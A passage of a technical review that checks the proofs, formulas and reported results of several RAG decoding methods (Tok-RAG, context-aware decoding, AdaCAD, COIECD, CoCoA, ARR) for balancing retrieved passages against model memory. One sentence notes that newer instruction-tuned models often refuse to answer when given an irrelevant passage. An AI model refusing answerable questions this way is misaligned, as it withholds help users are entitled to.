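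**A step in the proof of Theorem 1 is false.** Let β be the weight that the model gives to the retrieved concept after reading the passages. The proof contains the inequality

2 TV(p_R, βp) ≤ 2β TV(p_R, p)

where TV is total variation and p is the distribution under the retrieved concept. Suppose that p and p_R are equal. The right side is then zero. The left side is the sum of the absolute differences between p_R and β times itself, which is 1 − β. The inequality therefore fails whenever β is below 1, which means whenever the model gives any weight to its other concepts.

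This error affects the result. Suppose β is 0.6 and the retrieved concept reproduces the passages exactly, so the contradiction is zero. The other concepts have the remaining weight, so ‖Φ‖ is 0.4, and Theorem 1 implies that D is exactly 0.4. But D depends on what the other concepts predict. After "The capital of Australia", almost every concept would continue with "is", so D would be close to zero. If the other concepts gave all their probability to tokens that the retrieved text rules out, D would be 0.8.

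Adding 1 − β to the right side makes the inequality valid. The upper bound in the example then becomes 0.8, which is correct. But the lower bound becomes zero or negative, because ‖Φ‖ always equals 1 − β and the added term cancels it. Distances are never negative, so this lower bound is uninformative.

**The bounds do not always move in the direction that Theorem 2 requires.** To prove the theorem, Xu and colleagues simplify the bounds to

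exp(−(completion − contradiction)) ± √(2 × contradiction)

They then hold the completion fixed and argue that both bounds fall as the contradiction falls. With the completion fixed at 1 nat, the values are:

| Contradiction (nats) | Completion − contradiction | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.39 | 1.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.04 | 0.85 |

The upper bound falls as claimed, but the lower bound rises because a smaller contradiction also means subtracting a smaller square root, which the proof does not account for. Even if both bounds fell, D could still rise while staying between them.

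The bounds in Theorem 1 suggest that the relationship becomes less reliable as the contradiction grows, although the paper concludes the opposite from its analysis of the largest possible error. ‖Φ‖ is a probability and can't exceed 1, so once the contradiction reaches 0.5 nats, the lower bound is at most zero. At 2 nats the upper bound is at least 2, the largest value D can have, so beyond that point the theorem is compatible with any D.

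The error analysis wrongly lets the exponential term grow without limit. In the full formula, a factor α multiplies that term, where α is the prompt's probability under z* divided by the prompt's overall probability. This factor falls as z* fits the passages less well, but Xu and colleagues treat it as a constant.

**Theorem 3 needs the converse of what its proof provides.** The proof assumes that completion and contradiction are equal, and derives that p(·|z) and p(·|z*) are the same distribution, so the model had already learned what the passages contain. From this it derives that p0 equals p_R(x), and therefore that D = M.

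Two different distributions can be equally far from a third. Suppose there are only two possible passages, and p_R gives each a probability of 0.5. One concept gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both concepts have a divergence of 0.511 nats from p_R, even though they favor different passages.

Even if we accept the inference, the proof shows only that D = M when benefit and detriment are equal. A system that measures D and M relies on the converse, that benefit and detriment are equal when D = M, which the proof does not cover. D and M can also be equal because the model's prediction with the passages is halfway between its original prediction and the retrieved text's distribution. If p0 is (0.9, 0.1), the retrieved text has (0.1, 0.9), and the model outputs (0.5, 0.5), both distances are 0.8, although the passages have changed the prediction a great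 deal.

The cases on either side of the threshold are based on Theorem 2, which relates the balance of benefit and detriment to D alone. M differs from token to token, so the same value of D can be smaller than M at one token and larger at another.

### What the rule compares

Comparing D and M could still work as a rule even if the argument for it fails. The comparison shows whether the output with passages is closer to the retrieved text or to what the model would have said without them.

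The table gives probabilities for Canberra, Sydney and anything else. The first two rows use the original Australia example. In the third, an irrelevant retrieved passage about wildlife supports neither city but still shifts the probabilities of a model that had rated Canberra slightly more likely.

| Passage | p0 | p1 | Retrieved text | D | M | The rule keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, names Canberra | (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.9 | Canberra |
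| False, names Sydney | (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.9 | Sydney |
| Irrelevant, on wildlife | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) | (0, 0, 1) | 1.7 | 0.4 | Canberra |

The rule handles the irrelevant passage well. The model's preferred answer switched to Sydney, but nothing in the passage supports Sydney, so the rule returns to the answer the model gave without the passage. It would catch many cases in which added text changes the output without giving a reason for the change.

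The rule can't distinguish the true passage from the false one because, as in the earlier argument about swapping two answers, exchanging the cities in all three distributions leaves both distances unchanged. If a false passage changes the model's answer to match it, the output moves close to the retrieved text and away from p0, which the rule counts as benefit.

### How Tok-RAG chooses a token

Tok-RAG, the decoding method that Xu and colleagues base on the theory, replaces D and M with similarities between word embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words. It doesn't compute completion, contradiction or any other divergence between passages. It runs the model with and without the passages in parallel, using the same prefix for both runs. If the runs agree on the next token, Tok-RAG uses that token. If they differ, it picks one of the two tokens and appends it to the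 shared prefix, whereas some other decoders mix the distributions.

The next-token distribution of the retrieved text, p_R(x), is hard to obtain because no run of the model produces it. Xu and colleagues estimate it from the model's internal activity in three steps.

1. They choose a layer. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, attention from the current position to the retrieved text peaks at around layer 23. (Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens.) From about layer 24, the provisional predictions of the two runs begin to change in different ways, which the method detects with JSD between successive layers. Xu and colleagues interpret this as the model first finding relevant material in the passages and then merging it with its own knowledge. The method takes the midpoint between the attention peak and the start of the divergence, rounded down.
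2. At that layer, each token in the retrieved text receives two scores. One is the attention it gets. The other is the similarity between its embedding and that of the token whose logit rises most between the chosen layer and the last one.
3. They multiply the two scores for every retrieved token and apply a softmax, the function that turns a list of numbers into probabilities.

The method then computes an average word embedding for each of the three distributions: with passages, without passages, and the estimate for the retrieved text. If the average with passages has a higher cosine similarity to the average for the retrieved text than to the average without passages, Tok-RAG keeps the token generated with passages. Otherwise it keeps the token generated without them.

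Replacing distances with cosines removes the limited connection to Theorem 3. D = M is a condition on probabilities, and no theorem in the paper shows that the two cosines are equal when it holds. Averaged embeddings may also barely distinguish Canberra from Sydney, a weakness they share with MMD and Wasserstein distance.

The softmax in the last step is also odd. Both scores are outputs of a softmax, so they and their product lie between 0 and 1. A softmax over such numbers can make one token at most e, or about 2.7, times as probable as another. With 500 different retrieved tokens, the most probable one would have a probability of at most 0.54%, compared with 0.2% if all were equal. If the code follows the printed formula, the estimated distribution of the retrieved text is nearly flat at every step, and the passages' content has little influence on it.

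There is some evidence against such a pessimistic reading. When Xu and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, the comparison was more accurate in the middle layers than in others, but no fixed layer did as well as choosing a layer at each token. So either small differences in the flat distribution carry a useful signal, or the code doesn't match the formula.

### How well it predicts which run is right

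To test the comparison itself, Xu and colleagues cut sentences off at each token in turn and had the model predict the next token with and without retrieved passages. The correct label was "benefit" if the model predicted the actual next token only with the passages, and "detriment" if it did so only without them. They dropped tokens that the model got right both times or wrong both times.

The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for telling "benefit" tokens from "detriment" tokens. The best score among four other methods follows each Tok-RAG score. Those methods compared the two runs by the probability of the top token, by entropy, or by the consistency of the model's answers over ten attempts. The datasets are WikiText (Wikipedia articles), ASQA (questions that need long answers), Bio (biographies) and NQ (Natural Questions, which are real search queries).

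| Model | WikiText | ASQA | Bio | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 81.9 / 75.0 | 77.0 / 71.2 | 64.1 / 63.8 | 70.5 / 69.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.9 / 74.0 | 71.5 / 70.1 | 66.4 / 65.7 | 58.5 / 57.4 |
| OPT 6.7B | 68.6 / 65.9 | 72.3 / 70.1 | 66.3 / 65.8 | 57.9 / 56.2 |

Tok-RAG wins all twelve comparisons, and the paper marks all of them as statistically significant, but only two of the leads exceed three points, both with Llama 2. On search queries, the closest of the four to the factual questions RAG is usually used to answer, Mistral and OPT are not far above chance.

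Simply comparing the top token's probability in the two runs, without estimating anything about the retrieved text, reaches a surprisingly high 73.5 for Llama 2 on WikiText. So p0 and p1 alone are enough to predict most of what Tok-RAG can predict there, which fits the idea that confident predictions tend to be right when the passages aren't misleading.

The highest score may partly reflect the choice of data. The search database was Wikipedia, which is also the source of WikiText, so a retrieved passage may include the sentence that the model had to continue. Copying the passage would then be correct, which would raise the score of any measure of closeness to the retrieved text.

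Dropping the tokens on which the two runs were both right or both wrong is reasonable for testing how well the method chooses between them, but it makes the scores hard to translate into a gain in ordinary use, where such tokens may be the large majority. A choice between two wrong tokens still affects the rest of the answer, because both runs continue from whichever token the method keeps. The label also depends on one particular continuation, so a model that wrote "large" where the original had "big" would count as wrong.

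### Results on complete answers

Xu and colleagues also tested Tok-RAG on end-to-end question answering with Llama 2 7B. They varied the proportion of irrelevant passages from 0% to 100%. These passages ranked in the search tool's top ten but did not help with the question. They counted a response as correct if it contained the right answer.

| Dataset and passages | Standard RAG | Tok-RAG |
|---|---|---|
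| TriviaQA, all irrelevant | 43.8% | 53.5% |
| TriviaQA, none irrelevant | 81.9% | 85.7% |
| WebQuestions, all irrelevant | 23.9% | 32.9% |
| WebQuestions, none irrelevant | 53.1% | 57.3% |
| SQuAD, all irrelevant | 8.6% | 12.8% |
| SQuAD, none irrelevant | 67.2% | 68.1% |

Averaged over all three datasets and six proportions, accuracy is 56.1% with Tok-RAG and 51.4% with standard RAG. Tok-RAG also beat five other methods, all of which require either extra training or a separate model to judge the passages. When every TriviaQA passage was irrelevant, the best of these five was a filter that removes passages if a second model finds that they don't support an answer. It reached 50.8%, achieving most of Tok-RAG's gain over standard RAG. When no passage was irrelevant, the filter scored 79.1%, slightly worse than standard RAG, while Tok-RAG still improved on standard RAG.

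Scores also rose on longer tasks. On T-REx, where the model fills in a missing fact about a person or thing, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 68.7%. Similarity scores rose from 23.0 to 32.6 for generated Java code and from 15.2 to 17.6 for long answers to questions.

When all the passages are irrelevant, the obvious baseline is the model answering without them. The comparison doesn't include this closed-book baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 9.7-point gain on TriviaQA comes from choosing well between the runs and how much comes from simply including the run without passages.

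The noise in these tests is irrelevant text, like the wildlife passage, which the rule should handle. The tests don't use false text like the passage about Sydney, which the rule would probably misjudge. An off-topic page may distract a model, but it gives the model no particular wrong answer to copy. When a page plainly states a falsehood, models usually adopt it, and their output is then close to the retrieved text. The results are good evidence that Tok-RAG makes an older model more robust to poor search results, but no evidence that it can recognise a persuasive falsehood.

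Tok-RAG runs the model with and without context together on the graphics processor, as a batch of two. Xu and colleagues report that this takes little more memory or time than standard RAG, which took 17.5 gigabytes and 1.95 seconds on their hardware. Self-RAG, which trains the model to criticise its own passages, took 2.98 seconds. Tok-RAG requires no training, but it requires access to attention scores and every layer's hidden state, which commercial services do not normally provide.

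No one appears to have independently replicated these results or published a reply to the proofs. The figures come from one group's experiments with three models released in 2022 and 2023. Newer instruction-tuned models often refuse to answer when given an irrelevant passage, and it is an open question whether comparing two cosines would recover the answer they would have given without the passage.

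## Can decoding methods use the gap to choose between context and memory?

Decoding is the step that turns a model's probabilities into text. When a model predicts different tokens with and without the passages, Tok-RAG picks one of the two. A larger group of methods mixes the two distributions at every token, and several use the gap between them to set the passage's weight.

### One formula for mixing

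Jiang and colleagues show that the main methods share a formula. For each candidate token x, the new probability is

p_τ(x) ∝ p0(x)^(1−τ) p1(x)^τ

The symbol ∝ means the program rescales the results to sum to one. At τ = 0 the formula gives p0, and at τ = 1 it gives p1. Values between 0 and 1 interpolate between the two. Values above 1 extrapolate, making the exponent on p0 negative, which penalises tokens the model favoured without the passage.

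We can also write the formula as

log p_τ(x) = log p1(x) + (τ − 1) log [p1(x) / p0(x)] + constant

The log ratio on the right is the quantity that KL(p1‖p0) averages. Extrapolation therefore amplifies whatever change the passage caused. The table applies each method to the original Australia example, where the passage raises the probability of the city it names from 0.45 to 0.90.

| Method | τ | Probability of the city in the passage |
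|---|---|---|
| No passage | 0 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary decoding with the passage | 1 | 0.90 |
| Context-aware decoding, α = 1 | 2 | 0.98 |
| AdaCAD | 1.19 | 0.93 |
| COIECD | 1 | 0.90 |
| CoCoA, published formula | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| CoCoA, public code | 1.5 | 0.96 |
| ARR | 1.19 | 0.93 |

Every figure is the same whether the passage names Canberra or Sydney, as the earlier argument about swapping two answers requires.

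### A fixed strength

*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced context-aware decoding (CAD) to address models ignoring their context. In the paper's example, LLaMA was given a document stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answered that Argentina had won two. CAD uses a fixed α, so τ = 1 + α at every token.

Suppose the document lowers "Two" from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises "Three" from 0.1 to 0.4. Ordinary decoding still gives "Two". With α = 1, "Three" scores 0.4²/0.1 = 1.6 and "Two" scores 0.6²/0.9 = 0.4, so "Three" gets a probability of 0.80. This is an improvement if the document moved the model in the right direction but not far enough.

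Shi and colleagues used α = 1 on two tests where the context conflicts with the model's memory. In MemoTrap, the model has to give a familiar proverb an unfamiliar ending, such as completing "Better late than" with "early". NQ-Swap takes questions from Natural Questions and replaces the right answer in each document with a random name of the same kind. Both are scored by exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the expected one, ignoring details such as capitals and punctuation. CAD raised LLaMA 30B's score from 25.8 to 50.6 on MemoTrap and from 9.6 to 37.7 on NQ-Swap.

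On NQ-Swap, the expected answer is the false one in the altered document, so CAD's 28-point gain shows that the model followed the document more faithfully and was more often wrong about the world. Conflict was not the only reason for the low starting score, since LLaMA 30B scored only 23.8 even with the original documents, and 34.0 with CAD.

CAD did much worse on newer models when the passage matched the model's memory. *AdaCAD* reports that CAD raised Llama 3 8B's score from 47.8 to 77.9 on NQ-Swap but cut it from 85.7 to 40.2 on ordinary trivia questions.

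*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* gives an example of this kind of failure. The question is who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and the passage correctly names Michael Gambon. The model answers "Michael Gambon" with or without the passage, but CAD changes the answer to "Richard Harris", the first actor.

This can happen if, to use invented numbers, the model gives Gambon a probability of 0.90 and Harris 0.02 without the passage, and 0.80 and 0.15 with it. Gambon is still far more likely with the passage, but CAD scores him 0.80²/0.90 = 0.71 and Harris 0.15²/0.02 = 1.13. Gambon scores lower because the model already gave the correct answer a high probability without the passage, which left the passage little room to raise it.

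### Letting the gap set the strength

AdaCAD replaces the fixed α with the JSD between p0 and p1, measured in bits, at each token. Where the two distributions nearly agree, τ stays close to 1 and the output stays close to that of ordinary decoding. In longer texts, the JSD tends to be low at the start, so the method uses a minimum strength of 0.3.

To test it without conflict, the researchers built NQ-Synth. They asked Llama 3 70B to answer 500 questions without a document, then put its answers into the documents. The maximum JSD within an answer averaged 0.28 on this set and 0.45 on NQ-Swap. So the gap is larger when the document conflicts with the model's answer, but it is far from zero when the two agree.

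The table gives exact-match scores for Llama 3 70B. The last row comes from *CoCoA* (Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal, 2025), which tested a later method on the same two datasets.

| Method | NQ-Swap (conflict) | NQ-Synth (no conflict) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 51.6 | 88.2 |
| CAD | 79.6 | 64.0 |
| COIECD | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| AdaCAD | 62.8 | 86.4 |
| CoCoA | 80.8 | 86.6 |

AdaCAD keeps less than half of CAD's gain on NQ-Swap but avoids nearly all of CAD's loss on NQ-Synth. Across five question-answering sets with Llama 3 8B, AdaCAD averaged 62.6, while CAD averaged 59.2 even with α tuned separately for each dataset.

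Neither column measures whether the answers are true. For example, one NQ-Synth question is who wrote *We're Going on a Bear Hunt*, a book by Michael Rosen. Llama 3 70B had answered "Brian Urlacher", so the altered document names Urlacher as the author and the test counts that answer as correct.

*Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces COIECD, the third method in the table, which looks for conflict in individual tokens. It is based on the hypothesis that natural text stays within a narrow band of entropy. If a passage agrees with what the model knows, a token's information, −log p1(x), should be close to the entropy of p0. Tokens whose information falls outside the method's limits count as conflicting and get τ = 1 + α, while the others get τ = α. With the usual α =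 1, this means CAD for conflicting tokens and ordinary decoding for the rest.

The printed formula does not make this comparison. It subtracts the entropy of p0 from each token's information and applies a softmax to the results. Subtracting the same number from every input does not change a softmax, so p0 has no effect on the test. At the published settings, the test mainly checks for close competitors in p1. The likeliest tokens count as conflicting if at least two have more than a quarter of the top token's probability. Tokens with the very lowest probabilities also count as conflicting. In the Australia example, Canberra has no close competitor, so COIECD leaves its probability at 0.90, and it would do the same for Sydney.

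Yuan and colleagues used more realistic conflicts than NQ-Swap. They sorted real questions by whether the document conflicted with the model's own knowledge, and the documents were genuine, so following them was usually right. For Llama 2 13B on Natural Questions, COIECD raised exact match from 38.5 to 39.9 where there was a conflict and lowered it from 73.1 to 72.4 where there was none. CAD scored 40.5 with a conflict and 67.5 without one. With passages from a real search system, on questions the model could not answer alone, COIECD had almost no advantage over ordinary decoding, scoring 16.84 against 16.80. When Yuan and colleagues filtered out the bad passages, COIECD scored 35.8 and ordinary decoding 34.9.

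### Three signals in CoCoA

CoCoA combines the Rényi divergence of order 0.5, D, with two other signals. The entropy gap, ΔH, is the entropy of p0 minus that of p1. Peakedness, m, is the difference in probability between the top two tokens with the passage. Khandelwal and colleagues report that the combination raised Llama 3 8B's score from 44.6 to 49.3 on Natural Questions and from 47.8 to 79.2 on NQ-Swap.

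Their formula does not fit these results. They write that greater conflict should push τ towards 1. At their settings, the printed equations reduce to

τ = σ(5 log m − D − ΔH)

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The divergence has a minus sign, so a larger gap makes the passage count for less. Since log m is never positive, τ cannot exceed one half unless the passage raises the entropy.

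A τ below 1 is unlikely to have produced the gain on NQ-Swap. If the model's old answer is more probable than the document's answer both with and without the document, it is also more probable under every interpolation between the two distributions. Khandelwal and colleagues also report that fixing the weight at 0.5 raised the NQ-Swap score from 47.8 to 62.5, which is hard to explain for the same reason.

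Jiang and colleagues offer a likely explanation. They found that the public code adds another copy of the log ratio and sets the weight to a constant 0.5, which gives τ = 1.5 at every token. The code therefore runs CAD with α = 0.5, and the three signals have no effect. In their tests, CoCoA and CAD with α = 0.5 have identical scores to two decimal places with Llama 2 13B, but not with the other models. Their poor results for CoCoA are therefore stronger evidence against the public code than against the method that the paper describes.

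The same doubt applies to the original ablation, in which Khandelwal and colleagues removed one component at a time. In it, replacing Rényi divergence with KL lowered the NQ-Swap score by 2.5 points, while removing peakedness lowered it by 14.

### What interpolation and extrapolation optimise

Two theorems by Jiang and colleagues explain what the shared formula does.

The first covers interpolation. Among all distributions r that satisfy KL(r‖p1) ≤ ε, where p1 is the with-context distribution and ε is a chosen limit, the one that minimizes KL(r‖p0) is p_τ for some τ between 0 and 1. The proof sets the derivative of the constrained problem to zero, which makes log r a weighted average of log p0 and log p1 plus a constant. A smaller ε corresponds to a larger τ.

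The second covers extrapolation. Here p_τ minimises

KL(r‖p1) − η KL(r‖p0)

with η between 0 and 1 and τ = 1/(1 − η). CAD with α = 1 corresponds to η = 0.5. It looks for a distribution that is close to p1 and, with half the weight, far from p0.

Both theorems concern only distances from the model's own two distributions, p0 and p1. Neither theorem involves the true distribution q, so "optimal" here means the best compromise between p0 and p1, which may be a bad answer.

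To see when a change in τ changes the answer, let a be the right answer and b its rival, and let L(τ) = log [p_τ(a)/p_τ(b)]. The normalising constant cancels in the ratio, which leaves a straight line:

L(τ) = (1 − τ) L(0) + τ L(1)

The right answer is ahead when L is positive. Jiang and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- **Correction:** the model is wrong without the passage and right with it. The line crosses zero from below somewhere between τ = 0 and τ = 1.
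- **Resistance:** the model is right without the passage and wrong with it. The line crosses zero from above between 0 and 1, and a τ greater than 1 widens the wrong answer's lead.
- **Agreement:** the model is right both times. The line stays above zero throughout interpolation.

They conclude that correction needs extrapolation and resistance needs interpolation. The claim about resistance follows from the line, but the claim about correction does not, because ordinary decoding at τ = 1 already gives the right answer in correction as they define it. Extrapolation is needed in a fourth case, where the passage moves the model towards the right answer but a wrong answer remains more probable. The Argentina example is one such case, and its line crosses zero at τ = 1.23.

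Extrapolating along the same line also affects whether a model continues an answer or stops. It can exaggerate a slight preference either way, and the models in Jiang and colleagues' tests failed in different ways as a result. At τ = 2, Llama 3 8B copied whole sentences from the passage when "Sudan" was enough. Qwen2.5 7B stopped early and answered "Alexander" for Alexander Fleming. Mistral 7B produced strings of underscores and fragments of website boilerplate.

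### A benchmark with false passages

On NQ-Swap, a model scores well by following false documents. TriState-Bench, which Jiang and colleagues built to test all three cases, scores every answer against the truth. It uses 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms. Each fact comes with a true passage, a false passage and a question worded three ways. The false passage replaces the right answer with a plausible alternative, for example by naming John Adams as the first president of the United States.

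The researchers first asked each model all three questions about each fact several times, without a passage. They counted a fact as known if the model reliably answered all three correctly and as unknown if it reliably missed all three, and they dropped the rest. Unknown facts with true passages test correction. Known facts test resistance when the passage is false and agreement when it is true. Each model answered 400 questions of each kind.

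The benchmark excludes unknown facts paired with false passages, because neither the model's memory nor the passage has the right answer. This is reasonable for comparing decoders, but it means the benchmark never tests whether a model abstains when it most needs to.

### Signals of size and signals of confidence

A decoder that can move in either direction needs a signal to tell it which way to go. Jiang and colleagues compared four candidates:

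- **A:** the most likely token changes when the passage is added.
- **B:** the JSD exceeds 0.5.
- **C:** the entropy falls.
- **D:** the probability of the most likely token rises.

The first two signals show that the passage changed the output, and the last two show that it made the model more confident. The test was how often each signal separated correction from resistance. Signal A was barely better than chance, B did somewhat better, and C and D were clearly better than B.

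This is direct evidence against using the size of the gap to choose between context and memory. Correction and resistance both involve a large change in the output, so the size of the change is a poor indicator of which one occurred. Confidence works better because models tend to be more confident about facts they have learned.

The selection of facts probably strengthens this relationship. A fact counted as known only if the model gave it consistently across repeated samples and three wordings, which favours facts on which p0 is sharply peaked and excludes those the model recalls inconsistently. Models recall many facts inconsistently in ordinary use, so relative confidence may separate good passages from bad ones less well there.

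### Adaptive Regime Routing

The method that Jiang and colleagues propose, Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), uses signal D for direction and JSD for strength. With s as the JSD in bits,

τ = 1 + s if max p1 > max p0, and τ = 1 − s otherwise

In the first case ARR is identical to AdaCAD. Unlike AdaCAD, ARR can also move back towards p0. An earlier method by Zhao et al. (2024) compared the same two probabilities but used them only to decide how far to extrapolate. According to *AdaCAD*, this method sets α to max p1 if the passage raises the model's confidence and to 1 − max p0 if it does not. Since α is never negative, the method cannot give p0 more weight than ordinary decoding does.

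The table shows exact-match scores on TriState-Bench for four base models, with scores in the order correction / resistance / agreement. The baseline is greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token given the passage.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 2.0 / 91.5 / 91.0 | 0.0 / 71.8 / 71.8 | 0.0 / 74.3 / 74.3 | 0.0 / 94.3 / 94.3 |
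| Fixed τ = 0.75 | 70.5 / 17.8 / 81.8 | 66.0 / 15.8 / 80.8 | 73.0 / 3.5 / 87.0 | 71.5 / 11.3 / 94.0 |
| Greedy | 59.5 / 4.5 / 64.8 | 91.3 / 5.3 / 82.8 | 89.5 / 1.0 / 86.0 | 86.5 / 1.8 / 93.8 |
| AdaCAD | 51.5 / 3.3 / 48.5 | 91.0 / 2.3 / 83.3 | 81.3 / 0.8 / 82.3 | 85.3 / 1.8 / 93.3 |
| CAD, α = 1 | 21.8 / 0.8 / 21.3 | 70.5 / 0.3 / 25.0 | 25.8 / 0.3 / 36.3 | 66.0 / 0.5 / 72.5 |
| ARR | 75.0 / 33.3 / 76.8 | 88.0 / 22.5 / 82.0 | 85.8 / 15.8 / 88.3 | 84.3 / 17.0 / 93.8 |

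All the older contrastive methods, including COIECD and CoCoA, scored below 3.5 on resistance, while ARR scored between 16 and 33. But greedy decoding already scored 5.3 or lower, so the older methods could not reduce resistance much further. Even with greedy decoding, these models follow almost any false passage. CAD was designed for models that ignored their context, whereas these models follow it too readily.

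The most informative comparison is between ARR and a fixed τ of 0.75. ARR scores higher on both correction and resistance in all four models, whereas lowering the fixed τ below 0.75 raises resistance but reduces correction in all four. For Llama 3 8B, lowering τ from 0.75 to 0.25 raises resistance from 17.8 to 71.0 and cuts correction from 70.5 to 10.5. Relative confidence therefore improves both scores, which lowering a fixed τ can't do.

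Still, when the passage is false, a model using ARR misses most of the questions it can answer without a passage. Llama 2 13B scored 94.3 on these questions with no passage and 17.0 with ARR and a false passage.

Part of ARR's lead for Llama 3 8B probably comes from shorter answers. With greedy decoding, adding a true passage lowered that model's score from 91.0 to 64.8 on facts it already knew. Under exact match, a right answer counts as wrong if it runs on into a copied sentence, and pulling back towards p0 seems to stop the copying.

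Jiang and colleagues tested how much the measure of strength matters by keeping the direction rule and varying s with Qwen2.5 7B. The scores are exact match, averaged within each set.

| Strength | Four standard datasets | TriState-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| JSD | 40.1 | 63.3 |
| 1 − exp(−KL) | 35.8 | 62.1 |
| Constant 0.5 | 37.8 | 59.9 |
| Greedy decoding | 41.5 | 58.8 |

The paper credits the improvement on resistance to the direction rule, since all three versions beat every older method on TriState-Bench. KL does worse than a constant strength on the standard datasets, but this is weak evidence that JSD is the better divergence, because the two formulas also produce strengths of different sizes. In the Australia example, JSD gives a strength of 0.19 and the KL formula gives 0.38 if we use KL(p1‖p0), so a scaled-down KL might have done as well.

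### Where greedy decoding did better

The four standard datasets supply passages or tables that are meant to be trustworthy. On these datasets, ARR had a lower average score than greedy decoding for three of the four base models: 29.9 against 30.8 for Mistral, 40.1 against 41.5 for Qwen, and 36.7 against 37.6 for Llama 2. ARR raised the average only for Llama 3 8B, from 33.5 to 35.4. The largest drop was for Qwen on Natural Questions, from 60.4 to 48.4.

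That loss helps estimate when ARR is worth using. Suppose ARR lowers Qwen's score by 12 points when the passage is true and raises it by 14.8, its improvement on resistance, when the passage is false. ARR would then break even if about 45% of passages were false. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, because the two figures come from different questions and the gain applies only to facts the model knows. On TriviaQA, ARR raised Qwen's score from 39.2 to 44.9, so there it would be worth using even if no passages were false.

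TriState-Bench weights the three cases equally in its overall score, so a third of its passages are false. A method that resists false passages will look better on this benchmark than in a system with a reliable search tool.

Results were mixed for instruction-tuned models. ARR raised resistance from 0.8 to 24.5 for Llama 3 8B and from 2.5 to 26.5 for Mistral 7B. For Llama 2 13B, resistance rose from 0.5 to 11.0, but correction fell by about 18 points, so the overall score was six points lower than with greedy decoding. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the model being better at using passages than at recalling facts. Qwen2.5 7B answered in full sentences, so its exact-match scores were below 3 with every method and can't be used to compare them.

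### What relative confidence adds

*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* reaches a similar conclusion about direction with a different method. The method uses p0 if the JSD is small and the model is confident without the passage. Otherwise, it uses p1 if the model is confident with the passage, and falls back on CoCoA if neither condition holds. The paper reports that this fallback was rarely needed. Like Tok-RAG, the method gets most of its benefit from choosing one distribution and little from mixing the two.

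One of their questions asks when the United States normalised relations with China. Without context, the model gave the correct date, 1 January 1979, but a passage mentioning an announcement in 1978 changed its answer to "1978" under ordinary decoding, CAD, AdaCAD and CoCoA. Their method kept the correct date. But its first condition requires a small JSD, so the method still uses the context when a false passage changes the model's output a lot. The evaluation also favours returning to p0, because the distractor test includes only questions that the model had answered correctly and confidently on its own.

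Relative confidence is a useful clue because a model that is sure of an answer is more often right than one that is guessing, but it can't establish whether the context or the model's memory is right. In the Australia example, the model favours neither city, and either passage raises its confidence from 0.45 to 0.90. ARR treats both passages as corrections and raises the named city's probability to 0.93.

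ARR also does badly when a model is confident in a wrong answer. In the earlier example of a confident model, a passage naming the second city changed the two cities' probabilities from 0.95 and 0.03 to 0.05 and 0.93. Since 0.93 is less than 0.95, ARR sets τ to 0.26, which lowers the second city's probability to 0.14. The model goes back to favoring its original answer, which helps if that answer was Canberra and hurts if it was Sydney.

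A tiny difference can also change the outcome. If the passage had changed the two probabilities to 0.02 and 0.96, τ would have been 1.81, and the second city's probability would have ended up at 0.999.

The Argentina example goes wrong in a different way. The true document lowers the model's top probability from 0.9 to 0.6, because it makes the old answer less likely without fully establishing the new one. ARR responds to this drop in confidence by giving memory more weight, which lowers "Three" from 0.40 to 0.36. AdaCAD raises it, but only to 0.44, because the JSD is small. Only CAD, the crudest of the three methods, gets the answer right.

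## What changes when a correct or target answer is supplied?

People who evaluate a search tool, or train a model to filter its results, often have the answer, which is not available when a decoder chooses between context and memory. They can check whether a passage raised or lowered the probability of that answer, so they can measure the direction of the change as well as its size.

### Distance to a target

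In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) object that the earlier persuasion score, KL(p1‖p0), doesn't show which answer a context favors. In their example, a model starts with equal probabilities for four possible official languages of Austria. One context moves all the probability to German, and another moves it all to English. KL(p1‖p0) is log 4, or 1.386 nats, in both cases.

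Their alternative, the targeted persuasion score, requires the user to choose a target distribution σ and a cost for moving probability between each pair of answers. The score is

W(p0, σ) − W(p1, σ)

where W is the Wasserstein distance for the chosen cost. The score is positive if the context moves the model closer to the target.

In the simplest version, the target puts all its probability on one answer a*, and moving probability to a* from any other answer costs 1 per unit. Turning p0 into the target then costs 1 − p0(a*), and turning p1 into it costs 1 − p1(a*). The difference is

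p1(a*) − p0(a*)

With German as the target, the two Austrian contexts score +0.75 and −0.25. (The paper's printed cost formula has its arguments reversed, which would make every score zero, but the description in words is correct.)

Other costs give partial credit for answers close to the target. For film ratings from 0 to 9, Nguyen and colleagues set the cost to the difference between two ratings divided by 9. If the target is 9 and a review moves the model from putting all its probability on 1 to putting it all on 7, the score is 0.67. The simple version would give zero, because the probability of a 9 has not changed.

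This finer scale can reveal effects that are not visible in the model's chosen answer. Nguyen and colleagues placed one negative review among nine positive ones and varied its position. In four sizes of Qwen2.5, the negative review lowered the score most when it was first or last, but the models' ratings showed no such pattern. The effect was less clear in Gemma 7B.

The score needs a finite list of possible answers. The experiments used only the next token, so they cannot distinguish two answers that begin with the same token.

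### The target need not be true

The table applies the simple score to the original Australia example, in which the model starts with a probability of 0.45 for each city.

| | True passage | False passage |
|---|---|---|
| KL(p1‖p0) (nats) | 0.479 | 0.479 |
| Targeted score, target Canberra | +0.45 | −0.40 |
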